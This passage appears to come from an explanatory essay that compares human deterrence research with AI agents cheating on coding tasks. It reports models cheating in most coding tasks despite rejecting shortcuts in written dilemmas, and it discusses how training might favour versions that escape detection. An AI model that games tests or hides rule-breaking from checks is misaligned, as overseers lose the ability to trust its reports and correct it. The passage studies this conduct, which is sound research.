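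Hypothetical questions are a poor substitute for such experiments. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a model playing the citizens of imaginary countries committed fewer crimes when its instructions described harsher punishment. However, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas but cheated in 86 per cent of the coding tasks.

### Which human findings could carry over?

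The findings most likely to apply to AI agents, such as the hot-stove effect, are those that depend on the evidence a learner gets, regardless of what it feels. A model that has stopped breaking rules during training produces no violations for the training to reward, so it would not discover that checks had become laxer. Selection could also matter, because if undetected violations raise a model's score and developers keep the highest-scoring version, they will favour versions that escape detection, even if no version has learned anything about the risk of being caught. Both points are inferences from how training works.

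Danish audits worked mainly by correcting honest mistakes. Similarly, in the coding experiments, stating the rule stopped more cheating than announcing an observer, which suggests that some of the apparent cheating came from unclear instructions. In *CheatBench*, however, telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it.

Findings that rest on fear, money or reputation have no obvious equivalent in AI agents. An agent cannot spend the points it loses, so it has no financial reason for loss repair, and it has no job or family to lose if it is caught. It might still imitate human reactions because it learned from human writing. In Ozer and Nti's exploratory results, a history of failure and criticism raised cheating from 68 to 86 per cent among the three models that cheated in the main study, while a threat of shutdown made no difference. The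 bomb-crater effect has even less support, because the models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment were most cautious immediately after a loss. Nobody appears to have tested how a language model itself behaves in the equivalent of a tax game, with audits and fines.

The effect of an arrest fades partly because people's memories fade, but agents store experience differently. A note that an agent wrote after being caught doesn't fade, though it has no effect on later sessions that don't load it. If the agent keeps loading the note, it could overestimate the risk long after checks have stopped, or underestimate it long after they have become stricter. Lessons from training might weaken as developers train the model on other things, but no experiment seems to have measured how long the effect of a penalty on a model lasts.
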